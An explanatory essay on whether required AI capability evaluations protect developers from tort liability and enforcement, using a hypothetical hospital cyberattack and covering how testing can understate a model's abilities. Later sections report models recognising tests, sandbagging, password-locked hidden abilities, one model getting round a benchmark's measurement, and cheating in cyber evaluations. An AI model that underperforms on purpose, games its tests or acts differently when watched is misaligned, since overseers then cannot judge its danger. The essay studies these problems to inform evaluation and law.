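# Required AI Evaluations as a Defense Against Liability and Enforcement

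## What a passed safety test can do for a defendant

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Laws in California and the European Union now require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to assess their models for such abilities. Some American bills would also have given developers protection from lawsuits in return for testing. How much a good result helps a defendant in an American court depends mostly on tort law, each state's largely judge-made rules under which people sue for compensation when they are harmed.

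Take a developer whose new model falls under an evaluation law. The law requires a test of whether the model can help someone attack a computer network. The developer runs the test, the model fails at nearly all the tasks, and it therefore passes, in the sense that it stays below the danger threshold. The developer releases it. Eight months later a man with modest programming skills uses the model to write a computer worm, the worm shuts down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer. During the lawsuit an expert shows that the model could do this work all along, given better tools and more attempts than the testers gave it. (Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. Here there was too little of it.)

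### The negligence claim

The family would probably start with negligence, which Ramakrishnan describes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that the family suffered damage the law compensates.

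Duty is seldom hard to establish when someone has died. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that the patient never used the model. (A business that merely lost money when the hospital closed would have a much harder time, because negligence law protects against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.) The main dispute is over the role of the man who wrote the worm. If a defendant could not have foreseen a third party's misuse, courts tend to treat it as an "intervening cause" and not hold the defendant liable. The developer will argue that its test result made the misuse unforeseeable, since it looked for the ability and didn't find it. That argument is awkward because a legislature that orders a test for cyberattack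 ability has put every developer on notice that cyberattacks are a foreseeable use. Some courts have nonetheless shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse on policy grounds, and a court could do the same for AI developers regardless of the test result.

The test matters most on breach. The standard of care is what a reasonable company would have done in the circumstances, and Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies that formula to the design of AI systems. A defendant falls short when B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard able to stop the worm would have cost $2 million and that the worm did $500 million of damage. If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was $500,000,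 and leaving out the safeguard looks reasonable. If the chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $5 million, and leaving it out looks unreasonable. The passed evaluation is the developer's evidence for the lower probability. The family will reply that a reasonable developer would not have trusted that number. They will add that the formula also applies to the testing, since two more weeks of elicitation would have cost very little compared with the loss that a wrong estimate could lead to.

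OpenAI has already made the developer's side of this argument, though about mental-health testing rather than a capability evaluation. In the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the company told the court that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model "passed that testing", as shown by a public scorecard. A jury that hears about this result will also hear the complaint's allegation that, by Ramakrishnan's account, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before a Google product.

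To prove causation, the family must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, led to the death. If the carelessness lay in thin testing, the family must show that fuller testing would have exposed the ability, and that the developer would then have held the model back or added a safeguard that worked. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI developers, thinks this requirement will make it hard to hold them liable. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax it. When a company has failed to warn of a danger, for instance, many courts let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury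 may find that the act caused it. In a court willing to follow *Zuchowicz*, the expert's demonstration would probably be enough to get the case to a jury. The family must also prove that the attacker used this model and not another. The developer's logs may be enough to prove this if he used the model through its servers, but there may be no logs if he ran a downloaded copy.

A passed safety test can reduce the award to the family by helping the defendant avoid punitive damages. Courts may add these when a defendant showed reckless indifference to others, and an honest pass is good evidence against recklessness. The rest of the evaluation file may hurt the developer's case, since it could contain partial successes or a tester's request for more time. Ramakrishnan warns that such records help plaintiffs prove what a company knew, which gives companies a reason not to look hard for risks. Mukherjee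 and Chang cite Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses of the Pinto's fuel system, which a California court relied on in 1981 as evidence of Ford's knowledge.

### The product claim

The family may also argue that the model was a defective product. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but a federal court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot did. Plaintiffs can initially plead the same facts under both theories, as Adam Raine's parents do in their *First Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*.

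Product law recognizes manufacturing defects (where one unit departs from its design), design defects, and inadequate warnings. Every copy of the model could help write the worm, so the family would challenge the design and the warnings. Many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. This test is close to Hand's formula, and the evaluation is relevant in the same way. Other courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect, and a laboratory score that no consumer saw matters much less to that question. The developer can say it gave no warnings because it knew of no danger, but product law treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. Mukherjee and Chang would apply this rule to AI developers. Under it, the low score does not excuse the developer's ignorance if more elicitation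 was reasonable.

Product liability claims cover only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, so if the attacker had stolen the model from the developer's servers before release, the family would have to rely on negligence.

### Why breaking a rule counts for more than obeying it

If the developer had skipped the evaluation, the family's case would be easier because of a doctrine called negligence per se. Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, anyone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that followed and the victim belongs to the group it protects. The jury would not have to decide whether skipping the test was reasonable. The developer could still plead an excuse, such as having taken reasonable care in trying to comply, and the family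 would still have to prove causation. The rule varies by state. In Maine, a violation is only evidence of negligence, which the jury weighs with all the other evidence, according to the law firm Berman & Simmons in *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations*.

In the example, though, the developer did run the evaluation, and it gets no matching benefit. *Using the Regulatory Compliance Defense in Products Liability Cases in Virginia* (Quinn and Buchanan, 2005) describes the long-standing position that compliance protects a manufacturer only from a finding of negligence per se. The family can't rely on negligence per se, but it can still bring its ordinary claim.

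Complying with a safety rule doesn't by itself prove reasonable care. The usual explanation is that courts treat such rules as minimums. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be going too fast, though breaking the limit is already wrong. Courts treat industry custom similarly, and since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios, they have accepted that a whole trade can lag behind reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues also stress a practical reason. Regulators know less about frontier models than developers do, and the technology may change faster than the rules, while a court can look at what was reasonable in the particular case.

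In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) argues that courts defer to regulation more than this account suggests. He says they follow a legislature's or agency's policy decision whenever it bears on the claim, even if no statute requires them to. Compliance proves little when a rule only sets a minimum, but he would expect it to be a complete defense when regulators have fully resolved how much safety is enough.

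If Geistfeld is right, how much a court should defer to the evaluation law in the example depends largely on what the law specifies. A court would have reasonable grounds to defer if the law set the tasks, the amount of elicitation and the score at which a model may be sold. It would have almost nothing to defer to if the law required each developer to choose its own tests and publish the results, because that would settle very little about how much testing is enough.

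### From evidence to preemption

Legislatures can give compliance more legal weight than courts would on their own. The possible effects, from weakest to strongest, are evidence, rebuttable presumption, affirmative defense, immunity and preemption. This ranking is rough, because a presumption that covers every claim may be worth more to a developer than an immunity that covers few.

By default, a passed test counts as **evidence**. The family must prove negligence on the balance of probabilities. The developer can show the jury that it passed, and the family can attack the test on any ground, such as that it covered the wrong tasks, allowed too few attempts, or included none of the tools the attacker had. The traditional rule for design defects is similar. Wittlin writes in *Evidence of Compliance* (2025) that compliance is generally admissible in those cases but not decisive, and that Pennsylvania's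 Supreme Court broadly excluded such evidence from product cases in late 2023. Where jurors hear the evidence, they give it significant weight, according to Berman & Simmons, who write from the plaintiff's side and have no reason to exaggerate the point, so a pass may win the case for the developer even if it has no special legal status.

Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless the family brings enough evidence to the contrary. This may change less than it seems to, because the family had to prove carelessness anyway. The effect depends on what evidence the statute requires. If ordinary expert testimony about poor elicitation is enough, the family's position is roughly the same as it was without the presumption. But the family will probably lose if the statute requires "clear and convincing" evidence, or proof that the developer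 hid results from a regulator.

An **affirmative defense** requires the developer to prove that it met the statute's conditions, for example that it ran the required evaluation on the version it released and reported the results truthfully. If it proves this, the claim fails even if every allegation of carelessness is true. The expert's evidence of inadequate testing is then irrelevant, unless adequate elicitation is one of the conditions. The family can still argue, for example, that the developer retrained the model after the test or left out some of the required tasks.

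**Immunity** bars the claim whether or not the developer took reasonable care. It overlaps with the affirmative defense, since a defendant often has to plead and prove its immunity too, but immunity may let a judge end the case before the family sees the developer's files. Immunities usually have exceptions, often for fraud or willful misconduct, but the family might have to show that one applies without the documents that would prove it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online platforms broad immunity from liability for content they host, without requiring them to pass a safety test. Van der Merwe and colleagues think similar immunity would be ill-advised for frontier AI, but they leave open whether immunity conditional on meeting a standard might be worth having.

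*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a conditional shield for developers that join a system of private oversight. Its preferred version is a full safe harbor, a statutory promise of no liability for tort claims over users' misuse of a model. This would end the family's suit, but it would not protect the developer if its own staff had released the worm by running the model carelessly, because the safe harbor excludes harm from a developer's own use. As a fallback, the paper proposes a rebuttable presumption, which legislators could extend to all tort claims.

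**Preemption** removes the right to sue under state law when federal law expressly or implicitly displaces that law. The judge decides by reading the federal statute, so how careful the developer was is irrelevant. The family can argue that Congress never meant to reach claims like theirs, or that a savings clause (a provision leaving other rights to sue in place) preserves them. Results vary by statute. Of the 2011 Supreme Court decisions Geistfeld lists, one held that federal law barred design claims against vaccine makers, and another allowed a design claim over a seatbelt option that federal rules expressly permitted. Only federal law can preempt. If the evaluation law in the example were a state law, it could limit claims under that state's tort law, but a family injured elsewhere might be able to sue under another state's law.

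"Safe harbor" has a second meaning in AI policy. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor for outside researchers, under which AI companies would commit not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. This would protect researchers from the developer, but it would give the developer no defense against the patient's family. It might well help the family, who could cite an independent finding that the model could write worms.

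### When the state sues

The family's case is a private lawsuit, in which the plaintiff must show an injury and seeks compensation. In an enforcement action, a regulator or state attorney general sues on the public's behalf, usually for penalties or a court order, and often doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. Proof that the developer properly ran a required evaluation was one piece of evidence among many in the family's case, but it is close to a complete answer to a charge that the developer failed to run that evaluation.

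The developer is in a weaker position if the attorney general relies on a different statute. Under a consumer protection law, for instance, the dispute might be about whether the company's advertising overstated what the test had shown. The safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* applies only to tort claims, so a developer that used it to defeat the family's suit could still face a state suit under such a statute. State officials do sue AI developers. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the defendants. Likewise, a defense that a legislature writes only for enforcement actions does not help a developer against the family.

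## Why a dangerous model can pass a capability evaluation

In the hospital example, the model scored below the danger threshold in testing but could still write the worm. This can happen without anyone cheating, because testers make many choices when they build a capability evaluation, and almost any of them can lower the score.

### How testers build an evaluation

Testers start with a threat, meaning a particular kind of person doing a particular kind of harm, such as an amateur trying to shut down a hospital's network. If the developer assumes the amateur will only ask the model for advice, its tests won't measure what the model can do as an agent that issues commands to a computer and acts on the results.

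Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they choose a proxy task. In cybersecurity this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A harder option is a "cyber range", a simulated network that takes many steps to get through. A model may fail a proxy task for reasons unrelated to the threat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that a rigid answer key can lower a capable model's score, for example by rejecting answers in alternative units.

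The answer format can also hide an improvement. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that had them pick one correct answer from a list. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when the test's makers required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached a ceiling.

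The version of the model that testers receive may also be weaker than the product, because companies often keep training while the tests run. Safeguards can lower the score too, since a released model refuses many dangerous requests and each refusal counts as failing the task. Such a score is little evidence of what the model will do once someone finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with and without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, switched them off for its hardest cyber range. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so a developer that relied on the older model's result would have badly underestimated the newer ones.

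The next step is elicitation, in which testers write prompts, supply tools, and choose a scaffold, the surrounding program that lets a model work in a loop of actions and observations. They also decide how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets, and whether to fine-tune it (train it further) on similar tasks. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, places elicitation experiments in the design stage, before the main run. Without these experiments, testers have to guess how much the setup affects the results.

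The testers must also turn many attempts into a score and compare it with a threshold, which developers tend to write in words. For example, one way a model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Someone has to decide which test stands in for that ability and what score counts as having it, and a developer can pass a dangerous model by setting that score too high.

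Finally, a developer must choose how to treat unclear evidence. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that assumes a model is safe until a test proves otherwise could record a pass based on the same results.

### What a 2% success rate means

Suppose the model can write a working worm in 2% of independent attempts. A tester who tries once will see it fail 98% of the time. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, which is about 18% for 10 attempts, just over half for 35, and about 87% for 100. A tester can therefore honestly report that the model almost always fails, even though an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably get a working worm.

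A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 2% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 82% of the time. To rule out a success rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs 149 consecutive failures.

How much repetition helps an attacker depends on whether the attempts are independent. If the 2% is an average over 100 different tasks, and the model always solves two of them and never solves the rest, repeating a task doesn't help the attacker. Testers can check for this by repeating each task. The attacker must also be able to recognize the attempt that worked. That is usually easy in hacking, where an exploit either gives access to the system or doesn't, though repeated failures may alert the defenders. In biology, checking a single attempt could take weeks of laboratory work.

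Repeated attempts are fairly cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by UK AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that AISI's long runs cost around $10 each on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100 per run. At AISI's average, 100 attempts at one task would cost about $1,000. A full evaluation costs much more because it covers many tasks, but a plaintiff's lawyer would cite the smaller figure.

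### How much elicitation changes the score

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed cheap improvements made after a model's main training, such as connecting it to a web browser or generating many answers and picking the best. It estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" of each improvement, which is how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to reach the same performance without it. The gain exceeded 5 for most of the improvements and 20 for some, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

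These are rough estimates based on other people's experiments, and a gain on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task. But they mean that people who could never afford to train a model can make one considerably more capable after its evaluation. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protections start before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

Much of the 2026 work is about token budgets, which cap how many tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) a model may read and write before the test cuts it off. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only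 that the answer had been received. An attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
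| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are uneven, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether their answers were right and 9.3 points when they didn't. A hacker often gets that kind of feedback from the system under attack.

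Larger token budgets improve performance especially strongly on cyber tasks. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving when the test stopped them at 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. In the work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A separate UK AISI study of simulated attacks found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and noted that the extra budget required no particular technical skill from the operator. This makes it harder for the developer in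 the hospital case to argue that only an expert could have got more out of the model than its testers did.

By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) suggests that plain scaffolds were not understating models' abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, compared its own scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat it in only 14.5%. Raising the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

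The two sets of findings can be reconciled. METR started from a large budget, on software tasks. UK AISI also found gains of about 25% on software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found almost no further gain beyond the larger budgets that testers already commonly use. More elicitation raises scores until they level off, and where that happens depends on the task and the model. METR (2026) observes in a separate note on metrics that evaluators often report the score at the plateau, which isn't well defined if the score never levels off. A developer testing for cyberattack ability may therefore have no natural stopping point, and will have to justify the one it picked.

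### Recovering hidden abilities

Testers rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't easily measure how much they missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

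For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training the model on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. If the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, they could often recover the performance with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better attempts. Training on demonstrations is less reliable for abilities beyond those of the people writing them, and these may be the abilities that matter most in future models.

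In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues hid models' abilities with a training method that is harder to undo. Better prompts still brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked. A developer that tried only prompts therefore has weak support for claiming that its model lacks an ability. The claim is even weaker if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone can then do the fine-tuning the developer skipped.

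### Models that recognize tests

A model might also do worse on a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Performance was measured by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

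Li and colleagues showed that models can spot a test when asked directly, but models also do so unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. It also describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around the measurement. Recognizing a test can evidently inflate a score as well as lower it. Cheating can also inflate scores, and UK AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

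It is less settled whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model seemed to recognize the evaluation. These findings are about conduct, such as deception, so they are weaker evidence that models deliberately fail tests of ability (sandbagging).

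Still, the possibility limits what a pass can prove. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a behavioral test shows the least a model can do, but shows the most it can do only if the model cooperates, because a capable model can produce exactly the behavior of an incapable one. Developers can check for this, for example by fine-tuning the model or directly altering its internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved as it did with real users. An outside tester without access to the model's internals couldn't make this adjustment.

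### Error, concealment and sandbagging

When a capable model gets a low score, the law will care about the reason. The testers may have made an honest mistake. Perhaps they capped the budget at 2 million tokens because that was normal, or because a fixed cap kept the test affordable and let them compare the model with older ones. UK AISI itself used a cap of 2.5 million for one series of measurements and said openly that it might understate ability. In a negligence suit, the question would be whether a reasonable developer would have done more, and the answer depends on the date. According to UK AISI, extra budget rarely changed cyber results until the models of November 2025, and it published its evidence of the change in March 2026. A small budget is much harder to defend after that. But the developer could reply that no settled standard existed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated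 Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide in early 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". (NIST is the US government's standards institute.)

Under-testing can also be deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A developer would be doing something similar if it ran a long test that the model passed but published only a short test that the model failed. That could support punitive damages, and it is the kind of conduct that exceptions for fraud or willful misconduct are meant to cover. It is harder to judge a developer that stops testing when it sees that the score is still rising. The developer has not lied, but it had reason to know that the score was too low, and a jury might well find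 that reckless.

If the model itself deliberately underperformed, the developer may have been neither dishonest nor obviously careless. A court can't hold the model responsible, so the dispute would again be about what the developer should have anticipated. Greenblatt and colleagues warned in 2024 about both companies that hide abilities from auditors and models that sandbag in this way. By late 2026 a frontier developer could hardly claim to be unaware of this possibility, though it might show that it had used the available checks and found nothing.

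### What a careful evaluation can still show

A developer can defend itself without proving that its model was incapable, by arguing that the test was good enough to make the ability unlikely. Sometimes that argument will be right. A model passes the evaluation by failing its tasks, so the pass should lower the estimated risk less if a capable model would often fail them too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer initially saw a 30% chance that its model could write the worm, and that an incapable model would always fail the tasks. If a capable model would fail them 80% of the time on a weak test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 26% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)). If a capable model would fail them only 5% of the time on a thorough test, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. The two results would give very different estimates of the probability of harm in Hand's formula.

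The experiments give the developer's argument some support. Fine-tuning recovers many hidden abilities, some scores level off, and Zero Energy sharply separated one generation of models from the next. A flat curve under one setup doesn't rule out gains under another, as McFadyen and colleagues stress, but it is much better evidence than a single score at a small budget.

A reader can't tell a thorough test from a weak one by the score alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the testers elicited them is really a claim about a testing configuration. The standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose would have a report name the exact model version, the safeguards in place and any attempts to get around them, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and the results under other conditions. It would also have the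 developer state in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body could see them and vouch for them. UK AISI would add the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test, but then a reader could see that the test was poor. (The European Union's Code of Practice goes further and asks for adequate elicitation itself.)

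Reed and colleagues applied this standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. None of the reports fully described how testers elicited the model's abilities, and none gave concrete conditions under which its conclusions about those abilities would be wrong.

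## Product liability: compliance as evidence, presumption or immunity

Manufacturers of cars, clothes and medicines have cited passed safety tests in their defense for decades. Most American courts let the jury hear about the test but don't treat it as proof that the product was safe. Some state legislatures have given manufacturers stronger protection, and Michigan gave drug companies near-immunity from 1996 until 2024.

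### From tugboats to the Restatements

The usual starting point is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a case about industry custom. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The crews' own radio receivers weren't working, so they missed a forecast of worsening weather that would have sent them into shelter. Only one coastal line supplied radios, but Hand still held the tugs responsible. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Hand wrote, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

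The ruling was narrower than this famous line. The industry had no settled custom on carrying radios, and a good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable. Hand concluded that the owners who had thought radios necessary were right and the others were "too slack".

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers that publishes the Restatements, took a similar view of official rules. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a defendant who obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken extra precautions. Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which covers claims about design or warnings, a product that violates an applicable safety rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but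 may still find a defect.

The commentary to section 4 allows a court to make an exception and treat compliance as conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the exact design feature or warning in dispute, and came from a thorough and expert regulatory process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the regulator relied on false or incomplete information. Rules for AI testing may not stay recent for long. A rule that fixed the token budget for cyber tests in early 2025 could have been out of date by the end of that year.

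### Why courts treat standards as minimums

Official standards set only minimums and go out of date. They can also favor the companies they bind, which often help write them. *Products Liability*, a textbook chapter from the University of Iowa, describes the courts as where people turn when an industry has enough influence to keep regulation lax.

Passing a weak federal test did not protect a fabric manufacturer from punitive damages in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980). In 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove and her cotton flannelette pajamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, in which a laboratory holds a small flame to a strip of cloth for one second. But the textile industry had influenced the standard, and the manufacturer's own records showed that it knew how easily its flannelette burned. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld $1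 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

Manufacturers reply that an agency weighs a design's benefits and drawbacks for everyone who uses it, while a jury sees one injured person and judges the design in hindsight. This is a serious objection, particularly where a design that is safer for one user would be more dangerous for another. The Restatement rule answers it only in part, by letting the manufacturer explain the agency's reasoning to the jury.

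Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a fall from a mobile scaffold, that compliance with government or industry standards is irrelevant to a strict liability claim, because the claim concerns the product and not the care its maker took. Wittlin notes that only a small minority of states take this position. In those states, an AI developer facing only a strict liability claim might be unable to tell the jury that it had obeyed an evaluation law, though its test results might still be admitted as evidence of how dangerous the model was.

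### Two lawsuits over one car safety standard

In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), Honda defeated a lawsuit by pointing to a federal car safety standard, even though the statute on those standards contains a savings clause, now 49 U.S.C. § 30103(e). Under the older wording that the Supreme Court considered, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law."

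Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord and suffered serious injuries although she was wearing her seatbelt. The car had no airbag, and she argued that it should have had one. The 1984 version of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 required "passive restraints", devices such as airbags and automatic seatbelts that work without any action by the occupant. But the requirement was phased in, so manufacturers had to fit them in only 10% of their 1987 cars, and Honda had met that quota with other vehicles.

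The Court ruled for Honda, five to four. The statute expressly forbids states to set different safety standards for cars, but the majority held that this ban doesn't cover tort suits, because the savings clause implies that some of those suits survive. It also held that the savings clause rules out only an automatic defense, under which compliance would end all liability, and leaves in place the ordinary principle that federal law overrides state law that obstructs a federal objective.

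The case therefore depended on the Department of Transportation's aim. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found that the department had deliberately sought a mix of devices. In the 1970s many manufacturers had installed a mechanism that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up, and the public disliked it so much that Congress forbade the department to require it. The department feared a similar backlash against an airbags-only rule. Airbags could also injure people sitting out of position, usually children, and they added an estimated $320 to the price of a car. A mix would show which devices worked best and give companies time to invent better ones. A state tort rule requiring an airbag in every such car would have defeated this plan.

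Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He pointed out that the statute defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard". He thought state courts could have decided whether the case for airbags was already obvious in 1987 without harming the department's aims at all.

Mazda made the same argument about a later version of Standard 208 and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while sitting in a rear aisle seat of a 1993 minivan, which Mazda had fitted with only a lap belt. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The 1989 standard let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat, so a verdict for the family would have taken away a choice that federal rules allowed, just as in *Geier*.

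But the department allowed this choice for a different reason. It thought that requiring shoulder belts wouldn't be cost-effective, though it believed they would make the seat safer. It wasn't worried about public resistance and had no interest in a mix of devices. The Court held that the department's judgment about cost wasn't enough to block a lawsuit. Many federal standards reflect such a judgment, and if every one of them displaced state law, an agency could hardly ever set a standard that was only a minimum. In both cases the Court also gave weight to the government's position, which was that the airbag suit would obstruct its policy and the seatbelt suit wouldn't.

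Taken together, the decisions protect a company when the regulator had a policy reason for leaving companies free to do less than the plaintiff demands. Geistfeld sees this kind of implied preemption as another case of courts deferring to a relevant policy decision. On this reasoning, a federal rule that let AI developers pick their own evaluations would not block a lawsuit just by giving them a choice, but it might if the agency had explained that it wanted developers to try different methods, for instance to learn which ones worked.

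### The Autopilot verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal (2026), George McGee was bending to look for a dropped phone when his 2019 Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

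The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, lists three defects that the plaintiffs alleged in Autopilot's design: drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for, the car had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and its automatic braking didn't respond to hazards outside its lane. The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The jurors put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. They valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

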